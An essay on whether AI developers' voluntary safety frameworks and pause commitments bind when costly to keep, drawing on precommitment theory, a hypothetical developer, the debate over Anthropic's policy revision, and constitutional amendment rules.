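# Precommitment and constitutional rigidity: whether AI safety commitments bind when they become costly to keep

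## Pause commitments and the power to change them

A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on how it tests its models for severe dangers and what it will do if it finds them. It usually sets one or more capability thresholds, which are stated levels of dangerous ability, such as the ability to help an amateur build a biological weapon, that trigger a duty for the developer. The heaviest such duty is a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or deployment when a model crosses the threshold and the required safeguards are missing. Most of these promises are voluntary, and the company that writes one can usually rewrite it. People disagree about whether such a promise still binds the company once keeping it becomes expensive. Economists and constitutional lawyers were working on versions of this question long before anyone applied it to AI.

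Companies began publishing these frameworks in late 2023. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), 12 companies published or updated a framework during 2025, and a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some of these practices into legal requirements.

### The Seoul commitments and the if-then form

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the UK government announced that sixteen organisations had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, along with Zhipu AI from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. In December 2025, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, still listed six signatories without a framework, including Mistral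 AI and Zhipu AI.

AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, has an archived copy of the full text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). In paragraph II, the companies agree to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to check how close their models are to those thresholds. In paragraph III, they agree to explain which safeguards will keep the risk below the thresholds. Paragraph IV contains the pause commitment, in which they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard can do so.

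Two other features of the text affect whether that sentence binds. The companies are to go ahead only if "they assess" that the remaining risk is below the threshold, so each company judges its own case, although it may take outside evaluations into account. And the preamble, which describes the commitments as voluntary, allows the signatories' approaches to "evolve in the future" because the science is still developing. A company that changes its approach owes the public an update with its reasons, but it does not need anyone's permission.

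Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea in 2023, explained the general pattern, the if-then commitment, in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place and will delay deployment or development for as long as that takes. The form is attractive partly because people can agree on it while disagreeing about when, or whether, the danger will arrive. Those who expect dangerous models next year can hope for strong safeguards soon, while anyone who thinks such models will never arrive can regard the promise as little more than a duty to run tests.

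The company policies that Karnofsky compared in 2024 differed in how firmly they committed to a pause. OpenAI would deploy only models that it rated "medium" risk or lower after safeguards, and would continue developing only those it rated "high" or lower. Anthropic had a pause commitment, which it has since removed. Google DeepMind's policy gave the company more discretion. If a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company would put the work on hold "or implement additional protocols", and it had not yet decided which safeguards applied to which threshold.

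### An invented developer

A simpler case than any of these is a hypothetical developer, Larkfield, whose framework fits on one page and has one threshold. A model crosses it if its advice would give a person with a college education, but no specialist training, a better than 10 percent chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon, given six months and $50,000. (Karnofsky offers these figures as illustrations.) The framework requires one safeguard, a test in which a team of outside specialists must try for four weeks to get such advice out of the model, and fail. Until a model over the threshold has passed that test, Larkfield will not release it or train a stronger one. The last clause lets Larkfield's board change any part of the framework by majority vote, provided the company publishes the new text and its reasons.

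Larkfield can never observe the 10 percent directly, because nobody can run an experiment that gives amateurs the model and some basic equipment to see how many of them build a weapon. As the Carnegie Endowment primer explains, developers rely on substitutes. They can set volunteers laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless organism, which is slow and expensive, or they can ask the model questions in biology and chemistry, which is quick but much easier for the model than the real task. A poor score on these questions is good evidence that the model is far from the threshold, but a high score is harder to interpret, so some developers build in a buffer and act when tests suggest that a model is getting close. Even with a fixed threshold, deciding whether a model has crossed it takes a good deal of judgement.

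### Ulysses and his crew

The standard illustration of a promise to oneself comes from Homer's *Odyssey*. Ulysses has to sail past the Sirens, whose song draws sailors to their deaths. The goddess Circe has warned him, and he wants to hear the song and survive. While he can still think clearly, he plugs his men's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and orders them to tie him tighter if he begs to be released. When he hears the song, he signals to the men to free him, and two of them add more rope. They untie him once the ship is out of earshot.

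In social science, precommitment means removing some of your own later options, or attaching penalties to them, because you expect to choose badly later. Jon Elster did most to bring the story of Ulysses into the field, though he later came to doubt that it fits constitutions as well as it fits individuals. His *Ulysses Revisited* (2000) surveys the methods of precommitment. People can remove an option, penalize it, make it available only after a delay, or keep themselves from knowing that it exists. They do so to guard against passion, changes in their preferences, and time inconsistency.

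The ropes alone would not have held Ulysses for long, because he was the captain and an ordinary crew would have untied him when he told them to. He therefore also ordered his men to ignore his later orders. That order was a rule against revision, since it stopped him from changing the plan, while the ropes only stopped him from acting against it. The men who controlled the ropes had wax in their ears, so they could not hear the song and did not share his temptation. Larkfield's threshold and its promise to pause are something like the ropes, but it has nothing like the order, so the same directors who would be tempted by a profitable release can vote to change the page.

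### Time inconsistency

Time inconsistency occurs when the plan that is best today will no longer be the plan one prefers when the time comes to carry it out. For example, someone might set an alarm for six to go running, then prefer to sleep when it rings. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that the problem can arise without weakness of will, even for a government that is far-sighted, well informed and consistent in its aims.

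One of their examples is a flood plain. Suppose society does best if nobody builds houses there, but once houses stand there, it is worth paying for dams and levees to protect them. The government announces that it will never build levees. If people believed this, they would live somewhere else. But they can work out that the government will want to protect the houses once they are built, so they build them, and the army engineers then build the levees.

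Some invented figures illustrate the trap. Suppose living on the plain is worth 5 to the residents, levees cost the public 10, and a flood without levees would do 30 in damage. If nobody builds houses, the total is 0. If people build houses and the government protects them with levees, the total is 5 − 10 = −5. If people build houses and the government keeps its promise to refuse levees, the total is 5 − 30 = −25. Before there are any houses, the best policy is to refuse levees and be believed, because then nobody builds and the total is 0. Once the houses exist, the choice is between −5 and −25, so a government that cares about the total will build levees. Everyone can foresee this, so people build houses and society ends up at −5.

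The general argument uses a model with two periods. Let S be the social objective, π₁ and π₂ the government's policies in the two periods, and x₁ and x₂ what the public does. People look ahead, so their first decision depends on both policies: x₁ = X₁(π₁, π₂). Their second depends on the first as well: x₂ = X₂(x₁, π₁, π₂). A government that picks π₂ when the second period arrives takes x₁ as settled, and chooses the policy for which

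(∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

A government that could fix π₂ at the outset would have one more term to add to the left-hand side:

(∂X₁/∂π₂) · [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)].

This term represents the effect of the later policy on the public's earlier behaviour. In the flood plain example, it is the effect of expected levees on the decision to build. By the second period people have already made that decision, so a government choosing the best policy from then on has no reason to count this effect. The two conditions agree only when the extra term is zero, which happens when expectations of the later policy do not change early behaviour or when the change does not affect S.

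A promise alone does not restore the missing term. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion*, a plain-language account of the same idea, notes that people may treat a policymaker's announcements as cheap talk if the policymaker can go back on them. Kydland and Prescott looked to institutions instead. A law against building on the flood plain would solve that case. For economic policy more broadly, they wanted rules simple enough that any departure would be obvious, and procedures that made the rules slow and difficult to change "in all but emergency situations". They suggested that Congress might legislate fiscal and monetary rules that took effect only after two years, which would apply Elster's device of delay to the power to change the rules.

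A pause commitment seems open to both forms of the problem. Larkfield's directors may find, like the runner at six, that a release looks different when it is close. But other people also act on the promise before the company has to keep it. A government may put off regulating because it expects the company to restrain itself, and engineers who worry about safety may take jobs there for the same reason. By the time a model crosses the threshold, Larkfield has had those benefits, so it has less reason to keep the promise than it had when it made it.

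### Breach, revision and the rules for changing rules

Suppose tests put Larkfield's new model at about 20 percent, twice the threshold. The outside specialists get past its defences in an afternoon. Better defences will take eight months to build, and a rival plans to release a comparable model in six weeks.

Larkfield could release the model anyway. That would be a breach, an act that violates a commitment still in force. Or the board could meet on Monday, raise the threshold from 10 percent to 30, publish the new page with an explanation of why 10 had been too cautious, and release the model on Tuesday. That would be a revision, a change to the commitment so that the act no longer violates it. In both cases the public is exposed to the same model with the same weak defences. But anyone can identify a breach by comparing what the company did with what it had promised, whereas after a revision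 the release complies with the current text, and a critic has to argue about whether the change was justified.

That argument can be hard to win, because some revisions are justified. The Carnegie Endowment primer describes the whole effort as prototyping and warns that many current tests and safeguards may look ill-conceived within a year or two. Thresholds are also partly a matter of convention. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, compares them to the number of hot days that count as a heatwave. Larkfield's threshold has no obviously correct figure, so a board that wants a higher one can usually find a respectable reason for it.

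An escape clause differs from a revision because it states in advance when a commitment may lapse. Karnofsky suggests one that would let a company stop adhering to its commitments if a rival who does not share them is close to building a more capable model. A company that relies on such a clause acts within its commitment as written, and outsiders can check whether the stated condition is met. Larkfield's page has no escape clause, so the rival's release does not excuse Larkfield.

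The remaining terms come from constitutional theory. Entrenchment means making a rule harder to change than ordinary rules. An amendment rule is the procedure for changing a constitution or framework, and a veto player is a person or body whose consent a change requires. Together with what happens in practice, these determine a rule's rigidity, or how hard it is to change. Larkfield's amendment rule requires a majority vote and a published explanation. The board is the only veto player, and it can change the threshold by the same vote it uses to set the marketing budget, so the threshold is not entrenched.

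People in power can have good reason to want more rigidity than that. In Kydland and Prescott's example, a majority of workers controls policy and could seize the capitalists' wealth. The workers might rationally prefer a constitution that forbids this, because people who expect to keep their wealth save more, and the additional capital raises wages. The limit benefits the workers only if savers believe that the workers cannot easily lift it.

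People disagree about what this implies for AI developers. Some argue that a threshold does not bind if the developer that set it can revise it when tempted to breach it. Others argue that a revisable threshold can still bind if the developer stands to lose staff, customers or the trust of governments by publicly weakening it. A third view is that developers should be able to revise their thresholds, because they set them early, on thin evidence, and a mistaken rule that nobody can correct may itself do harm. A fourth is that only an outside party, such as a regulator or a court, can hold the threshold in place.

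## The case that a threshold its author can move does not bind

People who argue that a revisable threshold does not bind have mostly made their case against Anthropic. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research group GovAI, Anthropic was the first developer to publish a safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which included a pause commitment. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), staff at METR, the nonprofit then promoting such policies, called them a first step that companies could take themselves and predicted that voluntary commitments would not adequately contain the risks.

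### An exchange in 2023

Soon after Anthropic published the policy, a critic complained in an online comment that it did not make clear when the company would pause, for how long, or what would allow it to continue. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that the conditions were very clear. He said the company would pause whenever it became able to build stronger models before it could meet the safety procedures for them. For the next level up, those procedures included protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) against theft, and a test in which leading experts would try and fail to get dangerous information out of the model.

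Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought this missed the point. He saw the security procedures as a checklist of things Anthropic already knew how to do and could do whenever it chose. He took a pause to mean that the company wanted to keep building stronger models but could not, and he could not picture that happening. Hubinger replied that Anthropic had promised to finish the checklist before it had a model of the next level, so it would have to wait if it fell behind. Habryka then opened a prediction market on whether the company would ever pause for this reason. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the market's estimate was about 0 percent by April 2026.

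That price does not show that revisable thresholds fail to bind. A company can avoid pausing by finishing its safeguards on time or by rewriting its policy, so one would expect the same price in either case. In this thread, Habryka objected that Anthropic could satisfy its conditions whenever it wanted, even if doing so was expensive, which is a different complaint from saying it could change them.

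Habryka came closer to the second complaint later that year in *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* (2023), a dialogue with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. He distinguished between a document that informs outsiders of what a company expects to decide and one that obliges it to decide that way. People seemed to him to be treating the new policies as binding, "no-take-backsies" promises, and he expected this to make companies reluctant to promise anything of substance. Anthropic had left its most important thresholds to be written later, which he took as a sign of this reluctance. He wanted something like a contract between developers and the public, in which a company said what it would do when a model reached a given capability. Greenblatt was less worried. He thought a published policy made it harder for a company to change course in a way that reduced safety, and he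 counted this as a benefit.

### The argument in steps

Early in 2026, Anthropic adopted a third version of its policy, which dropped the commitment to pause regardless of what its rivals did. Its staff gave several reasons, including competition and the difficulty of some of the old requirements. Habryka returned to his exchange with Hubinger and wrote that the condition that had mattered all along was whether Anthropic's leaders thought pausing was a good idea, because if they did not, they would change the policy. In his view, a company has not committed to pause "if you can simply change the commitment any time".

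1. A pause commitment is supposed to settle in advance what the developer will do once a model crosses the threshold.
2. The developer's leaders can change the commitment whenever they like, provided they announce the change.
3. If they think at that point that pausing would be a mistake, they will change the commitment and carry on.
4. If they think that pausing would be right, they will pause, as they would have done without a commitment.
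5. Whether the developer pauses therefore depends on what its leaders want at the time, and the commitment has settled nothing.

Habryka did not state the fourth step, but the conclusion depends on it. The third and fourth steps are both open to challenge. Changing the text might have such bad consequences that leaders who dislike the pause accept it anyway. The text might also change what leaders want, for instance because staff have spent two years preparing to meet it.

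He illustrated the argument with a website's privacy policy. A user worries that the site will share private messages, and the owner impatiently points to the line promising never to do so. A week later, the owner invokes a clause near the end that allows any change at any time, and sends the messages to strangers. When the user protests, the owner explains that the earlier answer was about the policy as it stood, not how it might change. Hubinger made a similar defence in 2026, saying that he had been answering a claim that the text was unclear, and that the text had been clear.

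Another Anthropic employee, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, wrote that updating a policy is completely different from violating it, and he listed things he would consider violations of the new version, such as knowingly misleading readers of a risk report. One commenter replied that most people had heard "we won't do this", not "we won't do this unless we publicly change our mind first". On that understanding, the original promise included an unspoken commitment not to change it, which the revision broke.

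The argument also yields a prediction, which Habryka says he made. The old policy was widely taken to mean that Anthropic would eventually have to protect its weights against state-backed hackers. He says he repeatedly told the company's staff that nobody could achieve this in time and that Anthropic would change the requirement before it fell due. The company did drop it. This fits his argument, but he expected the change because he thought the requirement was unachievable and that keeping it would have wrecked the company to nobody's benefit. The case is therefore weak evidence of what the company's leaders would do with a promise that was expensive but possible to keep.

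### Gain, breach and revision

A little algebra shows how much the argument depends on the price of changing the text. Let G be what the developer gains by going ahead, as its leaders see it, after they have subtracted their own worries about safety. Let b be the cost to the developer of a breach, and r the cost of a revision. When the commitment falls due, the leaders have three options. Pausing is worth 0, going ahead in breach is worth G − b, and revising the text before going ahead is worth G − r. They will pause only if both of the other figures are below zero, which means that the commitment holds only if

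G < min(b, r).

If G is negative, the leaders would rather pause anyway, so the commitment changes what happens only when G lies between zero and the smaller of the two costs. Habryka's argument describes the case in which r is close to zero. That range then shrinks to almost nothing, and whether the leaders pause depends almost entirely on whether they want to.

Larkfield, the invented developer, has a model that exceeds its threshold and still needs eight months to finish work on its defences. Suppose, for illustration, that releasing the model immediately is worth 100 to the company.

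| Cost of breach (b) | Cost of revision (r) | Pause | Breach | Revise | What Larkfield does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20 | 0 | −400 | 80 | Revises and releases |
| 5,000 | 20 | 0 | −4,900 | 80 | Revises and releases |
| 500 | 150 | 0 | −400 | −50 | Pauses |

In the first case, a breach would be ruinous, but the board can rewrite the page for 20 instead and come out 80 ahead. Multiplying the penalty for breach by ten, as in the second case, changes nothing, because Larkfield can still avoid it by rewriting the page. Heavy government fines for developers that violate their own frameworks would be similarly ineffective if developers could edit the frameworks freely. In the third case, the penalty is back at 500 but revision costs 150, so Larkfield pauses.

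Even then, Larkfield would keep the promise only while the release was worth less than the cost of revising it. If the release were worth 200, Larkfield would revise and come out 50 ahead. Heavier penalties for breach matter only when breach costs less than revision. If revision cost 600 and breach 500, a release worth 550 would tempt the board to break its word openly, and raising the penalty to 600 would stop it.

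The cost of revision, r, includes the time and votes a change needs and the reaction to it, including any loss of reputation. The critics partly agree with Greenblatt about the reaction. Mowshowitz wrote that after the revision Anthropic had "no commitments, only statements of intent", which seems to imply that r had always been zero. But he also described public anger as what had enforced the old policy, and he regretted the loss of commitments he called softly binding. If public anger deterred Anthropic at all, r was above zero, and the disagreement is about how large it was.

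How much a company loses by revising its policy can also depend on when it acts. Mowshowitz thought it better for Anthropic to announce the change in advance than to alter the policy quietly just before a release. If observers generally feel this way, a company that sees a costly pause coming can revise early, while no particular model is at stake, and lose less. The relevant r is then the least the company could have lost by changing the text at any time before reaching the threshold, not what it would lose by changing it on the eve of the release.

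The formula also omits a way to escape the commitment without breaching or revising it. Even if nobody can change the rule, someone has to apply it, and Larkfield's staff might decide that an ambiguous test result puts the model just under the threshold. If that reading would hurt the company less than revising the text would, raising r will not make the commitment bind either.

### What rivals can see

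So far the argument has concerned only the developer's own choice. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling concluded that a commitment influences other people only if they can see that its maker cannot undo it. In his best-known example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay no more than $16,000. Telling the seller this achieves little, because the seller can guess that the buyer would go higher. But suppose the buyer makes an irrevocable and enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now leave him worse off than not buying. Once he shows the seller the bet, the seller has to accept his price or lose the sale.

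The bet works only because it is irrevocable. If the third party were a friend who would cancel it for $100, the buyer could pay $19,000 for the house and $100 to the friend, and still be $900 better off than with no house. A seller who knew this would wait for the friend to cancel the bet. The $5,000 forfeit corresponds to b and the friend's $100 to r, and a seller who knows both will go by the smaller one.

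For a developer, rival companies take the seller's place. Suppose Larkfield tells its rival that it will hold back its model for as long as the rival does the same. The rival has to consider whether Larkfield's board might drop the promise and release the model a day later. If it might, the rival risks being the only one to wait, so it has reason to hurry. Larkfield would make a better partner if it could not rewrite its promise, even if its directors were no more honest.

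Schelling's point does not show that an unbreakable promise to pause would slow anyone else down. His buyer uses the bet to demand something from the seller, whereas a developer that promises to stop regardless of what its rivals do asks nothing of them. Karnofsky, who led the drafting of the third version of Anthropic's policy, has argued that some companies close behind the leaders would treat such a pause as an opportunity. Making a promise irrevocable helps most when the promise is conditional, such as an offer to stop if the others stop, because the others need to know that the offer will stand.

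### Three meanings of "cannot be revised"

People who say that a threshold binds only if the developer cannot revise it may mean that nobody can revise it, that the developer cannot revise it without someone else's consent, or that the developer cannot revise it quickly and easily. The argument does not support these three readings equally.

The objection is that the people who want to release the model can also rewrite the rule. This does not justify a threshold that nobody can change. If an independent body, rather than the directors, could raise Larkfield's threshold after hearing new evidence, the directors' wish to release would no longer decide the outcome, and the rule could still be corrected.

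A rule that can be changed only with an outsider's consent answers the complaint better, provided the consent is hard to get. An outside trustee who approves whatever the board sends adds only an hour to the process, so the cost of revising, r, stays at about 20. Under the inequality, r can also be raised without requiring consent. A developer that could revise alone, but only at a cost of 150, would still keep its promise when the gain was 100.

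The algebra strictly supports only the weakest of the three, that revision must not be both easy and quick. A delay alone can be enough to meet this condition. Suppose a change to Larkfield's page took effect only a year after the vote. Its defences will be ready in eight months, so the company could release the model under the old rule before the new one came into force. Voting for a higher threshold would gain it nothing, even if the vote itself took no effort and no outsider had a say.

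But Larkfield's board can change any part of the page, including a clause that imposes a year's delay. It could delete the delay and raise the threshold on the same day. A delay, or a requirement for a larger majority, slows the board only if the board cannot remove it by an ordinary vote, which depends on how the amendment procedure is itself protected from amendment. Public anger is different because the directors cannot vote it away. So a developer that wants revision to be difficult has to rely on something it does not control, either other people's reactions or a procedure it cannot waive. Habryka's argument supports the demand for outside consent only to that extent.

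### Whether anyone can be bound to himself

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes made a much older version of the argument, which does not depend on the cost of revision. In *Leviathan* (1651), he argued that a sovereign is not subject to the civil laws because he can repeal any law that troubles him, and a man who can be free whenever he wishes is already free. Hobbes concluded that nobody can be bound to himself, because whoever can bind can also release.

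Hobbes's claim is about obligation, whereas the inequality is about what the developer will do. With revision at 150 and a gain of 100, Larkfield will pause because revising would lose it more than it gained, but on Hobbes's view it is no more obliged to pause than before. The difference may not matter to someone who cares only whether dangerous models stay unreleased, but it does matter to someone who wants to know whether Larkfield has wronged anybody by changing the page.

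The usual reply is that only the person who receives a promise can release the person who made it. If Anna promises to lend Ben her car on Saturday, she cannot free herself by announcing on Friday that she has revised the promise, but Ben can let her off. Hobbes accepted this earlier in the same book, where he says a covenant ends only when it is performed or the other party forgives it. The rule does not constrain his sovereign because, in his theory, the subjects make their covenant with one another and the sovereign promises them nothing. So his argument applies to a safety framework only if the developer, like the sovereign, has promised nothing to anyone else.

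A framework rarely names the party to whom the company is making its promise. Habryka's idea of a contract between developers and the public assumes the most obvious candidate, but the public never accepted the offer and has no way of meeting to decide whether to free a company from its promise. If only the public could lift Larkfield's threshold, nobody could lift it even after it had proved to be a mistake. Governments can act for the public, and they received the Seoul commitments in something like that role, but the text let the companies change their approaches as long as they explained themselves. Fellow signatories could hold each other to their promises, though a competitor that wants to release its own model would be glad to free Larkfield from its promise.

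The people with the strongest claim are those who acted on the promise. On a website like the one in Habryka's example, they would include a user who kept writing private messages because of the owner's assurance. Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to its thresholds. Mowshowitz argues that people relied on Anthropic's promises and that breaking them has made the company harder to trust. Karnofsky replied that such complaints might have some truth to them, but that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who had promised what and who had made important plans because of it. Without those details, it is hard to say who has a right to complain and about what.

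What the company promised them also matters. If Anna tells Ben he can have the car unless she lets him know she has changed her mind, and he agrees, she breaks no promise by messaging him on Friday to say he can't have it. Anthropic's policy always allowed for revision, so anyone who relied on the text alone received roughly this kind of promise. Habryka accepts that even a promise like this would oblige the company to announce changes and follow its own procedure for making them. If employees gave the spoken assurances he reports, those went further. On Anthropic's side, Karnofsky concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that it had been easy to get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

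A person who received a promise without the exception has an answer to Hobbes, because the company could not release itself from that promise by editing a document. But the right to refuse to release the company does not include the power to stop it from changing the threshold. If one of Larkfield's engineers took the job because of the threshold, the board may owe her something when it raises the threshold on Monday, but it can do so without her vote.

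## How constitutions make rules hard to change, and how safety frameworks compare

Spinoza thought a king could bind himself, which Hobbes ruled out. In a passage quoted in Elster's *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he treats the fundamental laws of a state as the king's permanent decrees, so ministers who refuse an order that breaks those laws are still obeying him. He compares them to the crew who kept Ulysses tied to the mast. This works only if the ministers are willing to refuse, and modern constitutions try to ensure that someone can refuse by naming the people who must agree before a rule can change.

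Most constitutions make their rules hard to change, but not all do. Elster (1995), in *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process*, lists three features that distinguish a constitution from other law: people call it a constitution, it regulates fundamental matters, and it is harder to amend than an ordinary statute. He notes that New Zealand's constitution lacks the third feature because its parliament can change the text by ordinary legislation. Larkfield's one-page framework also lacks the third feature.

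### The devices

The most familiar device is a supermajority requirement. Under Article 79(2) of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, an amendment needs two-thirds of the members of the elected chamber, the Bundestag, and two-thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat, which represents the state governments. In a Bundestag of 630 members, an amendment needs 420 votes, so 211 members can block it by voting no or not voting. This protects a rule from a narrow majority, but not when nearly everyone voting is tempted to change it, as the directors of a single company might be.

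Delay helps more in that case. Under section 73 of the Finnish constitution, a majority in parliament can only put an amendment on hold until after the next election, when the new parliament must pass it by a two-thirds majority. The members who first wanted the change cannot complete it before voters have a chance to replace them. Parliament can skip the wait if five-sixths of those voting declare the matter urgent, which resembles the emergency exception Kydland and Prescott allowed.

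A constitution can also require the consent of people outside the legislature. Section 128 of Australia's constitution requires a referendum on every amendment two to six months after parliament passes it. The amendment needs a majority of voters nationally and a majority in at least four of the six states, so it can fail even if parliament passed it unanimously.

Some constitutions make certain clauses harder to amend than others. In South Africa, section 74 lets two-thirds of the National Assembly amend most of the text. A change to the Bill of Rights also needs the support of six of the nine provinces, and a change to the founding values in section 1 needs six provinces and 75 percent of the Assembly. Such tiers can extend to ordinary law. Elster reports that in the mid-1990s Hungary required two-thirds of parliament to amend certain "organic laws" that stood outside the constitution,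 while France required an absolute majority. Tiers let a country correct less important rules easily without making the important ones easier to change. A safety framework could use them to make its thresholds harder to change than its reporting schedule.

The last device is to forbid a change altogether. Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law rules out any amendment that affects the division of the country into states, the principle that the states take part in legislation, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20, which cover human dignity, democracy and the rule of law. The Federal Constitutional Court can strike down an amendment that violates this article. The US Constitution has a weaker version, because Article V allows an amendment to take away a state's equal vote in the Senate if that state consents.

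### The arithmetic of Article V

An amendment to the US Constitution must be proposed and then ratified. Congress can propose one by a two-thirds vote of each house. If every member votes, that takes 290 of the 435 representatives and 67 of the 100 senators, so 146 representatives or 34 senators can block it. Two-thirds of the states (34) can also require Congress to call a convention to propose amendments, though this has never happened.

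Ratification then takes three-quarters of the states. Three-quarters of 50 is 37.5, so an amendment needs 38, and the number that can block it is

50 − 38 + 1 = 13.

The 13 least populous states, which together could block a US constitutional amendment, had about 14.6 million people at the 2020 census, a little over 4 percent of the total for the 50 states. Congress usually sends amendments to the state legislatures. Every state except Nebraska has two chambers, and both must approve, so a single chamber in each of 13 states can block an amendment.

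When the founders wrote the three-quarters requirement, there were 13 states, so ten had to ratify an amendment and four could block it. That was already easier than under the Articles of Confederation, where any one state could block a change. Today 38 states must ratify and 13 can block, so an amendment needs approval from more separate bodies, but it also takes more of them to stop it. Counting veto players therefore gives only a rough idea of how rigid a rule will be. It also matters whether they tend to want the same things. Whether [rigid rules in fact last longer] is an empirical question.

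### Whether an amendment rule can change itself

Under Article V, no state can lose its equal representation in the Senate without its consent, and Wyoming will not vote to give up its senators. But Article V does not expressly protect this rule from amendment. Thirty-eight states might first delete it by the ordinary procedure, and then reduce Wyoming's representation by a second amendment. Whether they could do so lawfully depends on whether an amendment rule applies to itself.

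The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross argued in *On Self-Reference and a Puzzle in Constitutional Law* (1969) that an amendment rule cannot, taken literally, be used to amend itself. His example was section 88 of Denmark's constitution. An amendment must pass parliament, pass again unchanged after an election, and then win a referendum in which at least 40 percent of the whole electorate votes in favour. Suppose the Danes use this procedure to replace section 88 with an easier one. The reasoning that makes the new procedure valid would run as follows.

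1. The constitution can be amended by the procedure in section 88, and in no other way.
2. The Danes have used that procedure to adopt a new procedure.
3. The constitution can therefore be amended by the new procedure, and in no other way.

The conclusion contradicts the first premise, which cannot happen in a valid argument from consistent premises. Ross also objected that a rule referring to itself has no definite content. To find out what "this section" covers, a reader has to replace the phrase with the section's own words, which contain "this section" again.

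Ross knew that countries do change their amendment rules and that lawyers accept the results. In 1953, Denmark itself lowered the share of the electorate that must approve an amendment from 45 percent to 40. He concluded that a higher, unwritten rule must be at work, roughly that people should obey the authority set up by section 88 until it names a successor, then obey that successor until it names another, and so on. Under this rule, each authority passes on its power and no rule has to amend itself, but nobody can ever amend the higher rule.

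In *The Paradox of Self-Amendment* (1990), the philosopher Peter Suber accepted that the deduction contains a contradiction but denied that legal validity depends on this kind of deduction. He argued that an amendment rule can change itself because the officials and citizens who live under it accept the change as lawful, and he collected many cases in which they had. On this account, Ross's unwritten rule is unnecessary, and it is also odd as law because no legislature enacted it and none could repeal it.

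Suber's answer is more useful to someone designing a rule because it focuses on the people who must accept or reject the change. A court is unlikely to strike down an amendment merely because its logic is awkward, so the drafter should assume that the ordinary procedure can remove any protective clause unless the text prevents it.

The practical answer is double entrenchment, which means also protecting the clause that protects the rule. If Larkfield's framework required five of its seven directors to approve a higher threshold, four of them could delete that requirement first, just as they could delete a year's delay. If changing the requirement also took five votes, the four would need a fifth director's vote.

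South Africa's constitution requires a 75 percent vote to change its founding values, and the same vote to change the subsection that sets this requirement. New Zealand's Electoral Act does not protect its own rule in this way. Section 268 requires 75 percent of members of parliament, or a referendum, to change such matters as the voting age, but a bare majority could lawfully repeal section 268 first. The protection remains in place because governments have refrained from doing so.

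British judges discussed the two-step move in 2005, in a case about the ban on hunting with dogs. The Parliament Act 1911 lets the House of Commons pass most laws without the consent of the House of Lords, but not a law extending a parliament's maximum term. Lord Bingham thought the Commons could use the Act to remove that exception and then extend the term. Most of the judges who addressed the point disagreed, because they read the exception as also preventing the Commons from using the Act to remove it. Most German constitutional lawyers likewise read Article 79(3) as protecting itself from removal. Courts therefore sometimes add protection that the drafters left out, but a company's framework usually has no court to do this.

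### Ways round the text

Even a doubly entrenched clause can lose its force without being amended, most drastically when a country replaces its whole constitution. The Articles of Confederation required every state legislature to agree to any alteration, and Rhode Island refused to send delegates to the convention of 1787. The delegates wrote a new constitution that would take effect among the ratifying states once conventions in nine states had approved it. Elster finds that countries almost always write new constitutions during or after a crisis, such as a revolution, a defeat in war or the collapse of a regime, although Sweden did so in 1974 without one. Drafters can try to make replacement harder. Spain's Article 168 applies the country's strictest amendment procedure to a total revision as well as to the protected clauses. Germany's Article 146, by contrast, expressly allows for a new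 constitution that the German people freely adopt.

Governments can also change a constitutional rule more quietly, by reinterpreting it. Article 9 of Japan's constitution renounces war, and amending it would require the support of two-thirds of all members of each house and approval in a referendum. For decades, Japanese governments held that Article 9 allowed the country to use force only to defend itself. In July 2014 the cabinet resolved that Japan could also, within limits, help defend an ally under attack. This involved no change to the text and no referendum. A stricter amendment rule would not have prevented it, and the difficulty of amendment may have been one reason the cabinet chose reinterpretation.

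A rule can also lapse through disuse. The Canadian constitution still lets the federal government strike down provincial laws within a year of receiving them, but it last did so in 1943, and most Canadian lawyers now consider the power defunct. Larkfield's four-week specialist test could lapse in the same way if the company gradually stopped running it but left it on its page, and a reader comparing versions of the page would see no change.

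### Whether one legislature may bind the next

These devices all belong to constitutions, which override ordinary law. It is less clear whether a legislature can entrench one of its own statutes, for example by requiring a two-thirds vote to repeal it. The traditional answer in Britain and the United States is no, because each legislature has the same authority as the one before.

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule attacked that answer in *Legislative Entrenchment* (2002). They found no basis for it in the text of the US Constitution and argued that legislatures already bind their successors by borrowing money, signing contracts, selling public land, and confirming judges who serve for life. Entrenchment could also be valuable for the reason Kydland and Prescott gave, for instance by making people confident enough in a tax rule to invest. They did not consider it a special objection that an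 entrenched statute might turn out badly, since the same is true of constitutions and many irreversible decisions.

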